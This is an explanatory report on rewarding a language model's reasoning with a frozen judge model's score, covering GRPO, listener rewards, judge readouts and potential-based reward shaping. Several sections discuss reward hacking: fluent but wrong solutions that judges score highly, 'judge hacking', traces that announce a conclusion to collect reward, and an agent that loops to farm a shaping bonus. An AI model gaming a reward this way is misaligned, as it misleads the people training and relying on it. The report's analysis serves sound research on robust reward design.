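# Using a Frozen, Independent Model to Score Another Model's Reasoning as a Reward

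## What does it mean to reward one model's reasoning with another model's score?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and making whatever scored well more likely. For large language models, the score (the reward) often comes from a simple check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches an answer key. Some newer methods add a second model, the judge, which reads what the model being trained (the policy) wrote, including its reasoning, and scores how sound or persuasive the text looks. That score becomes part or all of the reward. A judge is frozen if its weights stay the same while the policy trains.

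An answer key only sorts outputs into right and wrong, while a judge model can distinguish better from worse within each group. A judge can also score outputs on the many tasks that have no answer key. But its score measures how a text affects a reader, not whether the text is true.

### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one, so the same question can yield quite different outputs on different tries. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. Many models write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of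 thought, before they answer.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write it as a reward of zero at every token except the last. A trace of several hundred tokens therefore gets only one bit of feedback, and a wrong step in the middle gets the same credit as the correct steps around it if the final answer is right.

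The loop itself is short. Sample several outputs for one question, score each, then adjust the weights so that the better ones become likelier and the worse ones less likely. "Better" needs a point of comparison, and the most common choice in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. GRPO compares each output with the others for the same question:

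A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the output's reward, A is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that output, and a negative one lowers it. Each update is usually limited by a cap on how far any probability ratio can move and a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

In a group of four outputs, each gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If one is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right output gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. If two are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. A right output gets a larger advantage when right outputs are rarer, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this is a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. If all four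 are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question.

A group often gives no signal because its outputs are all right or all wrong. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, this happens to a group of G outputs with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With four outputs, that is one group in eight at p = 0.5 but about two in three at p = 0.9. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. About 69% of the groups gave no signal: 55% were all wrong and 14.5% all right. The formula gives only 32% at the model's average accuracy. The actual share is higher because the model almost never solves some questions and almost always solves others.

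In the same experiments, groups of eight brought the model to 81.7% accuracy, while groups of four left it at 28.4%, barely above its starting point. *DRIFT* (2026) makes the related point that questions of medium difficulty teach the most. At least 83% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong outputs when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Nie and colleagues also tried giving every right output +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, and reached 73.8% with groups of four. So a judge isn't needed just to get a training signal from groups whose outputs are all right or all wrong.

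A graded score can also serve as the reward, and it carries different information. If all four outputs are right and a judge gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39, so the policy has something to learn. But scores of 0.69, 0.67, 0.66 and 0.64, whose differences are a tenth as large, produce the same advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale. When nothing else separates the group, a judge's faint and possibly meaningless preferences therefore affect the update as much as its strong ones. A judge that returns the same number for every output adds no ranking, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves in a lemma.

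### From answer keys to judges

Learned scorers predate the current wave of work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short behaviour clips and trained a reward model to predict their preferences. By 2022 researchers had applied this method to summarisation and then to general instruction following, as Bista (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers to tell right from wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. AI feedback came next, replacing some human judgments with a model's. Constitutional AI, the best-known early version, had a model critique and revise its own outputs against written principles. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just its end, were developed largely for mathematics, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) credits Uesato and colleagues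 (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) among their originators.

Process reward models already had the trade-off found in later designs. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are sparse but reliable, and hard to game when the check is trustworthy, while a process reward model gives denser feedback but has the biases and errors of a learned model. In many designs from 2025 and 2026, developers freeze an ordinary chat model and ask it a question instead of training a special scorer.

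Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, uses a simple method: give the judge a maths problem and a proposed solution, and ask whether the final answer is correct, Yes or No. The judge doesn't have to write an evaluation. Wang subtracts the judge's raw score for "No" from its raw score for "Yes" and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, which is the reward.

Freezing the judge is useful because a score of 0.8 comes from the same function at step 1 and at step 1,000. The drawback is that the judge keeps any blind spots it starts with for the whole run, while the policy keeps changing.

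### Three choices that define a design

The judge can read the trace with the answer removed, the whole output, or only the answer. Removing the answer changes the judge's task from checking whether the output is right to working out where the reasoning leads. A judge used this way is a listener, named after the reward in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025), which was built for models that predict which of two images people prefer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) also removes the answer, then has a verifier model predict it twice, once with the original question included and once from the trace alone. If the predictions agree, the trace counts as sufficient.

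Judges differ in how much information they get about the correct answer. Some compare the output with a reference answer. The verifier for Seed1.5 Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, does this and gives graded marks where exact matching is too crude. A reference-free judge gets only the problem and the candidate output, though it can attempt the problem itself before using the candidate's answer, which Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls committing first. Other cases fall in between. A rubric judge of the sort that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes gets a written criterion and answers True or False, and the policy earns the criterion's weight for a True. The listener of Gambashidze and colleagues does not see the correct choice, but the reward formula uses the probability that the listener gave to the image people preferred.

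The score can enter the reward in three ways. It can be the sole reward, which is the only option when no answer key exists. It can be added to an outcome reward. Or it can be gated, so that it counts only when the answer passes a check. *ReCode* (2025) does this for programming, counting the reasoning score only if the code passes its tests. *SAIL-RL* (2025) uses a stricter gate. It multiplies separate scores for the decision whether to think at length, the thinking, and the answer, so a zero in any of them makes the product zero.

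Yu and colleagues add their sufficiency score to the outcome reward with equal weight, and both run from 0 to 1. A wrong answer with a clear trace therefore gets 0 + 1, a right answer with a vague trace gets 1 + 0, and GRPO treats the two alike. With a gate, the score would count only when the answer was right, so the wrong answer would get nothing. But a gate also gives every response in an all-wrong group a reward of zero, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. In the training log of Nie and colleagues, all-wrong groups outnumbered all-right ones by nearly four to one, so a gated judge could have provided a learning signal in only about a fifth of the groups whose outcome rewards were all the same.

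Some methods combine a frozen model's scores with the outcome. For example, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-centres a frozen process reward model's scores according to whether the outcome was right, to remove the credit that fluent but wrong solutions would otherwise receive.

| Design | What the judge reads | What it knows | How the score enters |
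|---|---|---|---|
| Listener, Gambashidze and colleagues | Images, prompt and trace, without the final answer | Nothing, but the reward formula uses the correct choice | Added term |
| Sufficiency check, Yu and colleagues | Trace with the answer deleted, with and without the question | Nothing | Added term |
| Reference-free judge, Wang | Problem and whole solution | Nothing | Sole reward |
| Self-judging, Zhou | Question and answer | Nothing | Sole reward |
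| Rubric judge, *Grad2Reward* | Whole output | A written criterion | Sole reward |
| Verifier for Seed1.5 Thinking | Response | The correct answer | In place of exact matching |
| Gated trace score, *ReCode* | Trace | Nothing, but tests check the code | Gate |

Zhou's design is related to the others but does not quite belong with them. Its judge is the policy's own model, so it is not independent. Zhou also trains with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of accepted and rejected outputs instead of from group advantages.

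### How good is a judge?

This report uses four measures of how well a judge scores outputs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the judge scores a randomly picked correct output above a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the judge's scores match how often outputs are correct, so about 70% of the outputs that a calibrated judge scores at 0.7 are correct.

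None of these depends on the judge alone. Wang used the same 3-billion-parameter judge to score GSM8K solutions from two policies before any reinforcement learning, and its AUC was 0.844 on the smaller policy's solutions and 0.808 on the larger one's. Calibration also depends on the policy. Wang fitted it on samples from the untrained policies, and it may not hold once training has changed what they write.

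A judge with a respectable AUC can also give a poor reward. Wang set the threshold so that this judge accepted 80% of right solutions, but it then also accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong ones. That policy got roughly a quarter of its sampled solutions right. So out of 100 solutions, the judge accepts about 20 right ones (80% of 25) and about 20 wrong ones (26.5% of 75). About half of the solutions it accepts are therefore wrong, even before the policy has had any chance to learn which solutions the judge accepts.

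### Convincing and correct

Here is a made-up problem. A cyclist rides 30 km to a lake at 15 km/h and comes back along the same road at 10 km/h. What is the average speed for the whole trip? And here is a made-up solution:

> The ride out takes 30 ÷ 15 = 2 hours and the ride back takes 30 ÷ 10 = 3 hours. The distance is the same in each direction, so both speeds count equally. The average speed is (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = 12.5 km/h.

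The correct answer is 60 km ÷ 5 hours = 12 km/h. Yet the solution reads well. All its arithmetic is right, it gives a reason for its key step, and it even works out the two times needed for the correct answer, though it then ignores them. Someone skimming might well trust it more than a bare "60 ÷ 5 = 12".

The problem determines whether 12.5 is correct, but whether the solution is convincing depends on the reader, and a reader who knows the trap will not be convinced. The reward also depends on the judge's design. A judge that must give the answer this trace leads to would give 12.5 with confidence, which is an accurate reading of the trace. That confidence can lead to a low reward only if the design uses the true answer at some point.

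Judge models can give high scores to wrong solutions. In one example from Wang, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave 0.82 to a solution in which every step is right until the last sum, which comes to 31 instead of 41.

When someone consults a judge once, such a mistake affects only that verdict, but in a training loop it also changes the model being trained. Suppose a reference-free judge scores four sampled solutions to the cyclist problem, giving 0.82 to the fluent wrong one, 0.60 to the terse right one, and 0.35 and 0.23 to two muddled wrong ones. Their GRPO advantages are +1.40, +0.44, −0.66 and −1.18. The update makes the right solution a little likelier, but it pushes the fluent wrong one up about three times as hard.

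## How does the listener reward work, and what did it achieve?

The listener reward of Gambashidze and colleagues depends on the right answer, unlike the judge's score in the cyclist example. It would give no bonus to a trace that leads a reader confidently to 12.5 km/h.

Gambashidze and colleagues built the reward for predicting people's taste in images. A text-to-image program draws two pictures from one prompt, people vote for the one they like better, and the policy has to predict the winner. The policy is a vision-language model, a language model that takes both images and text as input. Models that predict such votes are useful mainly as rewards themselves. Developers train image generators against them, or generate a batch of images and keep the one that scores highest.

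*Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards* (2025) had already reported that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason about preferences generalised better than models fine-tuned directly on the votes. Gambashidze and colleagues found that plain GRPO also beat the existing baselines, but that its accuracy dropped significantly when the policy's reasoning trace contradicted the judgement of a second, frozen vision-language model. They therefore made agreement with the frozen model part of the reward.

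### From the trace to a number

For each pair of images the policy produces ten outputs, each with a trace and then a choice of image. The training code strips the choice from an output and passes the rest to the listener, together with the two images. The listener assigns a probability to each image as the answer. Call p the probability it gives to the image that people preferred. The listener term is

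max(0, p − 0.5)

and the total reward is

format + 0.5 × correct + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

The format part is 1 if the output has the required layout. The correct part is 1 if the policy's own choice matches the vote and 0 otherwise. The listener term depends on p, the probability the listener gives the correct image, and counts only the amount above 0.5, which is chance with two images. The term is therefore zero both for a trace that leaves the listener undecided (p = 0.5) and for one that makes it confident in the wrong image (p = 0.05).

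Here are four well-formatted outputs for one pair, with made-up values of p:

| Policy's choice | p | Listener term | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without the listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.725 | +1.29 | +1 |
| Right | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.525 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.2 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.29 | −1 |

With the listener reward, a correct output whose reasoning trace clearly supports its answer is reinforced more than twice as strongly as a correct output whose trace barely supports it.

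The wrong output with p = 0.90 probably contradicts itself. Since p is the probability the listener gives to the image people preferred, a high p means that the trace (or the images themselves) led the listener to the correct choice, but the policy then picked the other image. A persuasive case for the wrong image would push p towards zero and earn nothing.

### What the listener can and cannot change

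Among correctly formatted outputs, a right answer earns at least 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, even if the listener assigns the preferred image zero probability. A wrong answer earns at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and only when p = 1. This margin of 0.25 means a wrong answer can never outscore a right one, so the listener can only reorder answers that are equally correct. The equal-weight sum that Yu and colleagues use has no such margin.

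The formatting condition matters a little. A malformed output loses a full point, and correctness and the listener together can supply at most 0.75.

The bound protects the ranking, but GRPO's update also depends on how each output's reward compares with the group's average, so the listener has more influence than the bound suggests. For example, a group of ten might have one right output with p = 0.95, one wrong output with p = 0.90, and eight wrong outputs with p below 0.5. Without the listener, every wrong output has an advantage of −0.33. With it, the mean reward is about 1.09, and the wrong output with p = 0.90 gets a reward of 1.2, which raises its advantage to +0.49. The right output still has a much larger advantage (+2.89), but the update now also makes a wrong output more likely, including the token that names the wrong image.

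This is probably a reasonable tradeoff. Nearly all the tokens in that output belong to a trace that leads to the correct image, and only the last step is wrong, so reinforcing the whole output may do more good than harm. Still, the formula treats the two kinds of self-contradiction differently. An output with the right choice but a trace that points to the wrong image scores up to 0.25 lower than a consistent right one, while an output with the wrong choice but a trace that points to the right image scores up to 0.25 higher than a consistent wrong one.

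When a group's outputs are all correct or all incorrect, the whole learning signal comes from the listener reward. Capping that reward at 0.25 doesn't limit its influence in these groups, because GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the rewards.

### The results

Gambashidze and colleagues compared their full method with the same GRPO training without the listener term. They tested on ImageReward, an established collection of human votes on generated images, and on a newer collection of 1.2 million votes that they had not used in training. From the newer collection, they used the 5,139 pairs with the clearest votes, each with at least 20 voters.

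| Measure | GRPO without the listener | GRPO with the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageReward | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy on newer images | 72% (±1.2) | 76% (±1.2) |
| The same, with a fixed sentence in place of the trace | 73% (±1.2) | 70% (±1.2) |
| Outputs whose trace contradicts the choice | 10.1% | 8.3% |

The gain on ImageReward is 0.2 points, which is negligible. At 67% accuracy, distinguishing such a small gap from chance would take a test of more than 400,000 pairs if the two models' errors were unrelated, and around 100,000 if the models disagreed on only a tenth of the pairs. The entire ImageReward collection has about 130,000 pairs, most of them for training.

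There may be little room left for improvement on the ImageReward benchmark. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several widely used predictors on it. The better ones scored from 65.1%, for the original ImageReward model, to 66.8%, for HPSv3, which was trained on 1.3 million pairs, ten times as much data as the original. The listener-trained policy's 67.4% is slightly higher than all of these, but the comparison is loose because Su and colleagues scored each image on its own, while the policy looks at both together.

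The four-point gain on newer images is the main evidence for the method, and it is more than four standard errors of the difference. The table's margin of ±1.2 points matches the 95% sampling interval for an accuracy near 72% on 5,139 pairs, so it seems to cover chance variation in the test set. It would not cover variation between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe can reach different accuracies, and we can't estimate by how much from one pair of models. Gambashidze and colleagues report a gain of up to 6% on this kind of data in their abstract, but the accuracies for the 5,139 pairs support a gain of four points.

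The listener may help more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones because plain GRPO can learn habits that suit the training images but transfer badly. The listener never trained on the votes, so it rewards only traces that make sense to a general-purpose model. The reported experiments do not isolate this mechanism.

Self-contradictory outputs, in which the reasoning favors one image and the answer picks the other, fell from 10.1% to 8.3%. This is a smaller drop than one might expect from a term aimed directly at the problem. Part of the reason may be the uneven treatment described above, since the formula rewards one of the two kinds of contradiction. Gambashidze and colleagues list the remaining cases as a limitation and suggest a dedicated contradiction detector, which would need more computing. They also note that they did little tuning and used only 16% of HPDv2, one of the available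 collections of votes, so the figures may understate what the method can do.

### The fixed-sentence test

To test whether the policy uses its reasoning trace, Gambashidze and colleagues replaced the trace with the sentence "I have finished thinking" and had the policy choose an image immediately.

The policy trained without the listener scored 73% this way and 72% with its own reasoning, a difference within the noise, so it did not need the reasoning it wrote before its choice. The policy trained with the listener fell from 76% to 70%, a drop of about seven standard errors.

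Listener training made the model's choice depend on the trace. It also made the model worse without one. With a fixed sentence in place of the trace, it scores 70%, three points below the other policy. Some of the deciding seems to have moved from the choice itself into the text before it, which is desirable if the aim is a trace that people can learn from.

But the fixed-sentence test doesn't show which part of the trace matters. The policy might have learned to end every trace by stating that the second image is better, and then to copy that statement. Deleting the trace would then hurt just as much, whether or not the reasons before the statement played any part. Copying alone would not raise accuracy from 72% to 76%, so something earlier in the trace is probably useful.

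The same problem affects the reward. Removing the final choice from an output does not remove a conclusion that the trace has already stated. A listener that reads "the second image is clearly better" can give the second image a high probability even if the trace offers no argument for it. The label keeps the policy from being rewarded when that conclusion is false, but a correct conclusion without support can earn as much reward as a good argument. The listener therefore most directly rewards the trace for committing to the right image.

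One remedy is to hide the conclusion, as in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), where several listeners continue a trace that has been cut short. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) instead penalises the model for suddenly announcing the answer. In this text-only work on maths and coding problems, a "teacher" model gets both a question and its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A separate student model then reads the question and the explanation, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability that the student gives to the known solution. On its own, this would encourage the teacher to simply repeat the solution. A second term therefore compares, token by token, how likely the explanation is for the teacher, which has the solution, and for the student, which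 has only the question and the explanation so far. The reward falls as this difference grows, and a sudden announcement of the answer makes it large. Students with 7 billion parameters trained on these explanations averaged 49.5% on three hard benchmarks, against 46.6% for students trained on traces from far larger models.

The listener reward has no such term. With only two possible answers, blurting out the conclusion is also hard to distinguish from summing up.

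### An independent, calibrated listener?

Gambashidze and colleagues describe the listener as an independent model that returns a "dense, calibrated confidence score". Each of these words is slightly stronger than the experiments support.

The listener is a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model from which the policy started. At the first training step the two have identical weights, so the listener's p is the probability that the policy itself would give to the preferred image after writing that trace. Training then changes the policy while the listener stays fixed. This comparison is useful because a policy has gone wrong in some way if its traces no longer make sense to the starting model. But any blind spot in the starting model is present in both. A listener from another developer would be a stronger test, and it might also increase or reduce the gain.

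The listener also gets the images, so it could in principle identify the preferred one without using the reasoning trace. GRPO limits this problem because all ten outputs in a group concern the same two images. The effect of the images alone on the listener's prediction is the same for all ten, and adding a constant to every reward in a group leaves every advantage unchanged. Differences in p within a group can therefore come only from the traces.

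The images can shrink those differences. If the listener would give the preferred image a probability of 0.9 with no trace at all, an empty trace gets a listener term of 0.4 and the best possible trace gets 0.5. If the listener gives the wrong image such a high probability that no trace lifts the preferred image above 0.5, all ten outputs get zero and the term provides no training signal. How often this happens depends on how well the listener predicts human preferences, and it seems to predict them poorly. Su and colleagues asked the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the listener's base, whether each image was a good image of its prompt. Its answers predicted the human vote on ImageReward only 56.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

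The same model is good at checking what is in a picture. On tests of composition, position and counting, it averaged 89.4%, while HPSv3, a version of it fine-tuned on human votes, averaged 76.5%. An untuned listener is thus poorly suited to judging which image people like, but it should be good at noticing when a trace mentions a third cat that isn't there. That mix of skills may be better for scoring reasoning, though nobody has trained the same policy against both kinds of listener to test this.

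Gambashidze and colleagues report no measurement of calibration, and there is reason to doubt that it is good. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested open vision-language models from three families on four benchmarks, with and without a reasoning trace before the answer. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made the probabilities of the answer tokens worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They attribute this to the trace settling on a conclusion before the answer begins, so that the answer's probability comes to measure agreement with the trace. In one of their examples, a model misreads a 2-inch length as 3 inches both with and without reasoning, but it is more confident with reasoning, and its confidence rises as the trace approaches the wrong figure.

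Welch and colleagues had each model read its own traces, whereas the listener reads those of a policy that gradually diverges from it, so the effect may be weaker there. If the effect does hold, it does limited harm to the listener reward, because the formula uses the probability of the known answer. Overconfidence in a wrong conclusion therefore produces a low p and a term of zero.

The drawback is that the listener's signal can be sparse. If nearly every trace states a conclusion and the listener nearly always agrees with it, p will sit close to 0 or 1, and the listener term close to 0 or its maximum. A consistent right output then gets about 1.75 and a consistent wrong one about 1.0, and after GRPO's normalisation these two levels produce the same advantages as a plain right-or-wrong reward. The listener would make a difference only for the outputs that contradict themselves, roughly one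 in ten. Any real grading in the score comes from traces that stay undecided or make a weak case.

### What later designs changed

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment of Gambashidze and colleagues, on images or anything else. They left maths, programming and instruction following to future work. Several later designs also reward a trace by how probable it makes the known answer, but at least one, *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), takes that probability from the policy itself instead of a separate reader.

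Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, the closest related work in vision. Their policy gets a photograph and a stated need, such as something to hold soapy water, and must draw a box around a suitable object. The outcome reward is the overlap between this box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. When they trained an existing system on overlap alone, 15.8% of the boxes it newly got right came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training.

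Sun and colleagues' trace score is the policy's average probability for the tokens of the correct answer, given the trace. They argue that adding this score to the outcome reward doesn't solve the problem, since a good trace can then make up for a bad answer. The listener formula has the same weakness to a limited extent. A wrong choice gets 1.0 with a useless trace and 1.25 with a perfect one, while a right choice gets 1.5. Sun and colleagues therefore add a third term, the trace score multiplied by the overlap minus 0.1, which is positive when the box is roughly in place and negative when it misses.

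The penalty is mild. With the paper's weights, the two trace terms together equal the trace score times (0.9 + overlap), so a box that misses completely keeps 90% of its trace score, while a perfect box gets 190%. Unlike the listener reward, the total reward can rank a miss above a perfect box. A box with an overlap of 0.4, which counts as a miss in the paper's tests, gets 1.7 if its trace score is 1, while a perfect box with a trace score of 0.3 gets 1.57.

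Even so, the added terms helped. On everyday requests, the share of traces that named the right kind of object was 83.7% with the overlap reward, 85.1% with the trace score added and 86.6% with all three terms. On unusual requests, the figures were 71.5%, 73.7% and 75.0%. Adding the multiplied term without the trace score did slightly worse than overlap alone. The gains of about three points from using all three terms are similar to the listener's gains on newer images, but the reader here was neither frozen nor independent.

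In text, the closest counterpart is *Correct Is Not Enough*, which covers maths and code. The policy writes only a plan. A frozen model, the executor, reads the problem and the plan and produces the final answer or program, which an automatic check marks as right or wrong. The reward therefore uses the executor's success where the listener reward uses the listener's confidence. One half of the reward is the result of the check. The other half is a quality score for the plan, from a separately trained scorer, multiplied by the uplift, which is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it. Each rate is estimated from three attempts.

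Subtracting the success rate without the plan matters because the uplift multiplies the quality score. On a problem that the executor always solves unaided, the uplift can't be positive, so a plan earns no reward for a high quality score. If the uplift were a separate added term, the subtraction would be pointless because, as explained above, the unaided success rate is the same for every plan in the group.

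The paper includes a test of this for code, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the check alone brought the average pass rate to 52.3%, and the full reward brought it to 54.9%. The quality score rates how good the reasoning looks, and the uplift measures its effect on a reader. When the quality score counted without the uplift, the pass rate was 51.6%, lower than with the check alone.

The margins are small, however. With five executor attempts instead of three, the full reward reached only 53.2%, and with one attempt it reached 53.8%. The paper's explanation is that more averaging blurs the signal. A one-point difference in either direction is at least as likely to be noise, in which case the version without uplift may not really be worse.

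More evidence supports the comparison between the full reward and the check alone, which covers three starting models and eight benchmarks, with three runs for each figure. The full reward gave better results every time. The average gains on code were 2.0 to 2.6 points. On maths they were 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.7 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B. Plans were also shorter at the end of Qwen2.5-7B's training, averaging 136 tokens with the full reward and 166 with the check alone.

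The executor came from the same model family as the policy, so the policy might have learned to write reasoning that helps only related models. In a test of this possibility, the policy solved the maths problems without the executor. For Qwen2.5-7B, the full advantage over training on the check alone remained, at 70.2% against 65.6%. For Qwen3-4B, which already scored 71.2% before any training, the advantage was 0.3 points.

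## What does a graded score add to a right-or-wrong reward, and which model should give it?

A judge model outputs token probabilities, which the designer must convert into a single reward. The listener reward uses the probability the judge assigns to the preferred image. Other designs convert the probabilities differently, and this choice can change how the same judge ranks the same outputs.

### From a reading to a number

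The simplest way to get a graded score is to have the judge read the output and write a number, say from 1 to 5. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text, but many outputs end up with the same mark. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, found that a model tends to mark solutions generously and that whole numbers leave many of them tied. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a judge compare attempts at command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, and it gave both attempts the same mark in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging 16 marks per attempt cut the ties to 5.5%.

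The mark a judge writes is usually just the likeliest of several. Kwok and colleagues use the whole distribution and take its expected value:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

The judge might give one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another attempt a 50% chance of a 5, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the expected scores are 4.6 and 4.3.

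Kwok and colleagues compare written marks with expected values on two attempts to speed up a slow database query. The successful attempt compared its new query with the original on the real database. The failed attempt added indexes to a copy of the database and checked against the copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored the pair 100 times. Written marks put the successful attempt ahead 12 times and tied the two the other 88 times. The expected value on the same five-point scale put it ahead 69 times and behind 31 times. On a 20-point scale, the split was 77 to 23.

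The finer score turned ties into decisions, some of them wrong. GRPO learns nothing from a tie, but a wrong decision pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The finer score is still better on balance, because its net lead is 54 (77 − 23) rather than 12 (12 − 0). The gain across the benchmark was smaller than in this example, with the share of pairs the judge ranked correctly rising from 73.1% on the coarsest scale to 77.5% on a 20-point scale. A finer scale gives the judge no new knowledge, and averaging repeated readings reduces random variation but not consistent bias.

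Wang's Yes/No readout converts the gap g between the raw scores (logits) of the two words as follows:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A gap of 1.5 gives a score of 0.82. The curve flattens at both ends, so gaps of 6 and 9 give 0.998 and 0.9999. A judge that is sure of everything therefore barely separates its outputs. Kwok and colleagues saw this with TOPReward, a robot reward that uses the probability of "True" after a video of the robot. Its score often jumped to 1.0 almost at once, and its rank correlation with the order of the steps in the video was 0.57. An expected value from the same family of models, averaged over five readings, had a rank correlation of 0.97.

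Instead of asking the judge for a verdict, a designer can have it continue the trace and use the probability it gives to the tokens of an answer as the score. The listener reward uses the known correct answer, which someone has to supply. Du and colleagues use the answer that the solution itself gives, so they need no reference. They compared this with other readouts from one 7-billion-parameter model on finding the single correct solution among ten, where guessing gets 10%. Written marks got 13.3%, the Yes/No probability 16.6% and the probability of the solution's answer 27.1%. They attribute the difference to the model having had far more training in working through solutions than in grading them.

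Even the best of these picked a wrong solution nearly three times in four. It may also be risky to use as a reward, since the fluent but wrong solution to the cyclist problem would probably score high. The models that wrote the wrong solutions in this test had not been trained against the score, as a policy would be.

| Readout | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written mark | Only the judge's text | Generous marks and many ties |
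| Yes/No gap | Logits for two tokens | Scores crowd near 0 or 1 |
| Expected value over marks | Probabilities for all the marks | Keeps the judge's biases at a finer resolution |
| Probability of the known answer | The answer, and token probabilities | Depends on how the answer is worded |
| Probability of the output's own answer | Token probabilities | High whenever the trace leads to the answer, right or wrong |

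Every scoring method except the written mark needs token probabilities, which the public interfaces of several leading commercial models do not return. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the analysis and supply the probabilities. With one reading per pair, this method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written marks. With 16 readings, the results were closer, at 81.2% and 79.1%.

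GRPO ignores any constant added to a whole group's rewards, so miscalibration that shifts every score equally does no harm. Errors that differ between outputs for the same question do matter, such as inflated scores for long or confident outputs.

### Which bonuses are safe?

Adding any of these numbers to an outcome reward is a form of reward shaping, which can backfire. In a 1990s experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal got a bonus for making progress, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting the bonus.

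Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as a guess at how close the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever potential the designer picks, a policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

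The reason is that the bonuses cancel. With γ = 1 and states s₀ to s_T, the total bonus is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final potential is zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states that the shaped objective equals the original minus a constant. Single moves around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total bonus by looping.

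In tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if the potential of every final state is zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. The discount in the bonus must also match the one in the agent's return, according to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026). The potential may change during training, so a judge could in principle supply it even while the judge is being updated.

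For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the potential could be a judge's score for that text. Suppose a judge gives the cyclist problem 0.2 before any reasoning, 0.5 after the two travel times and 0.9 after the confident last line. The bonuses are +0.3, +0.4 and then −0.9 when the output ends and the potential drops to zero, for a total of −0.2. A very bad solution would also total −0.2, because the potential for this problem always starts at 0.2 and ends at zero.

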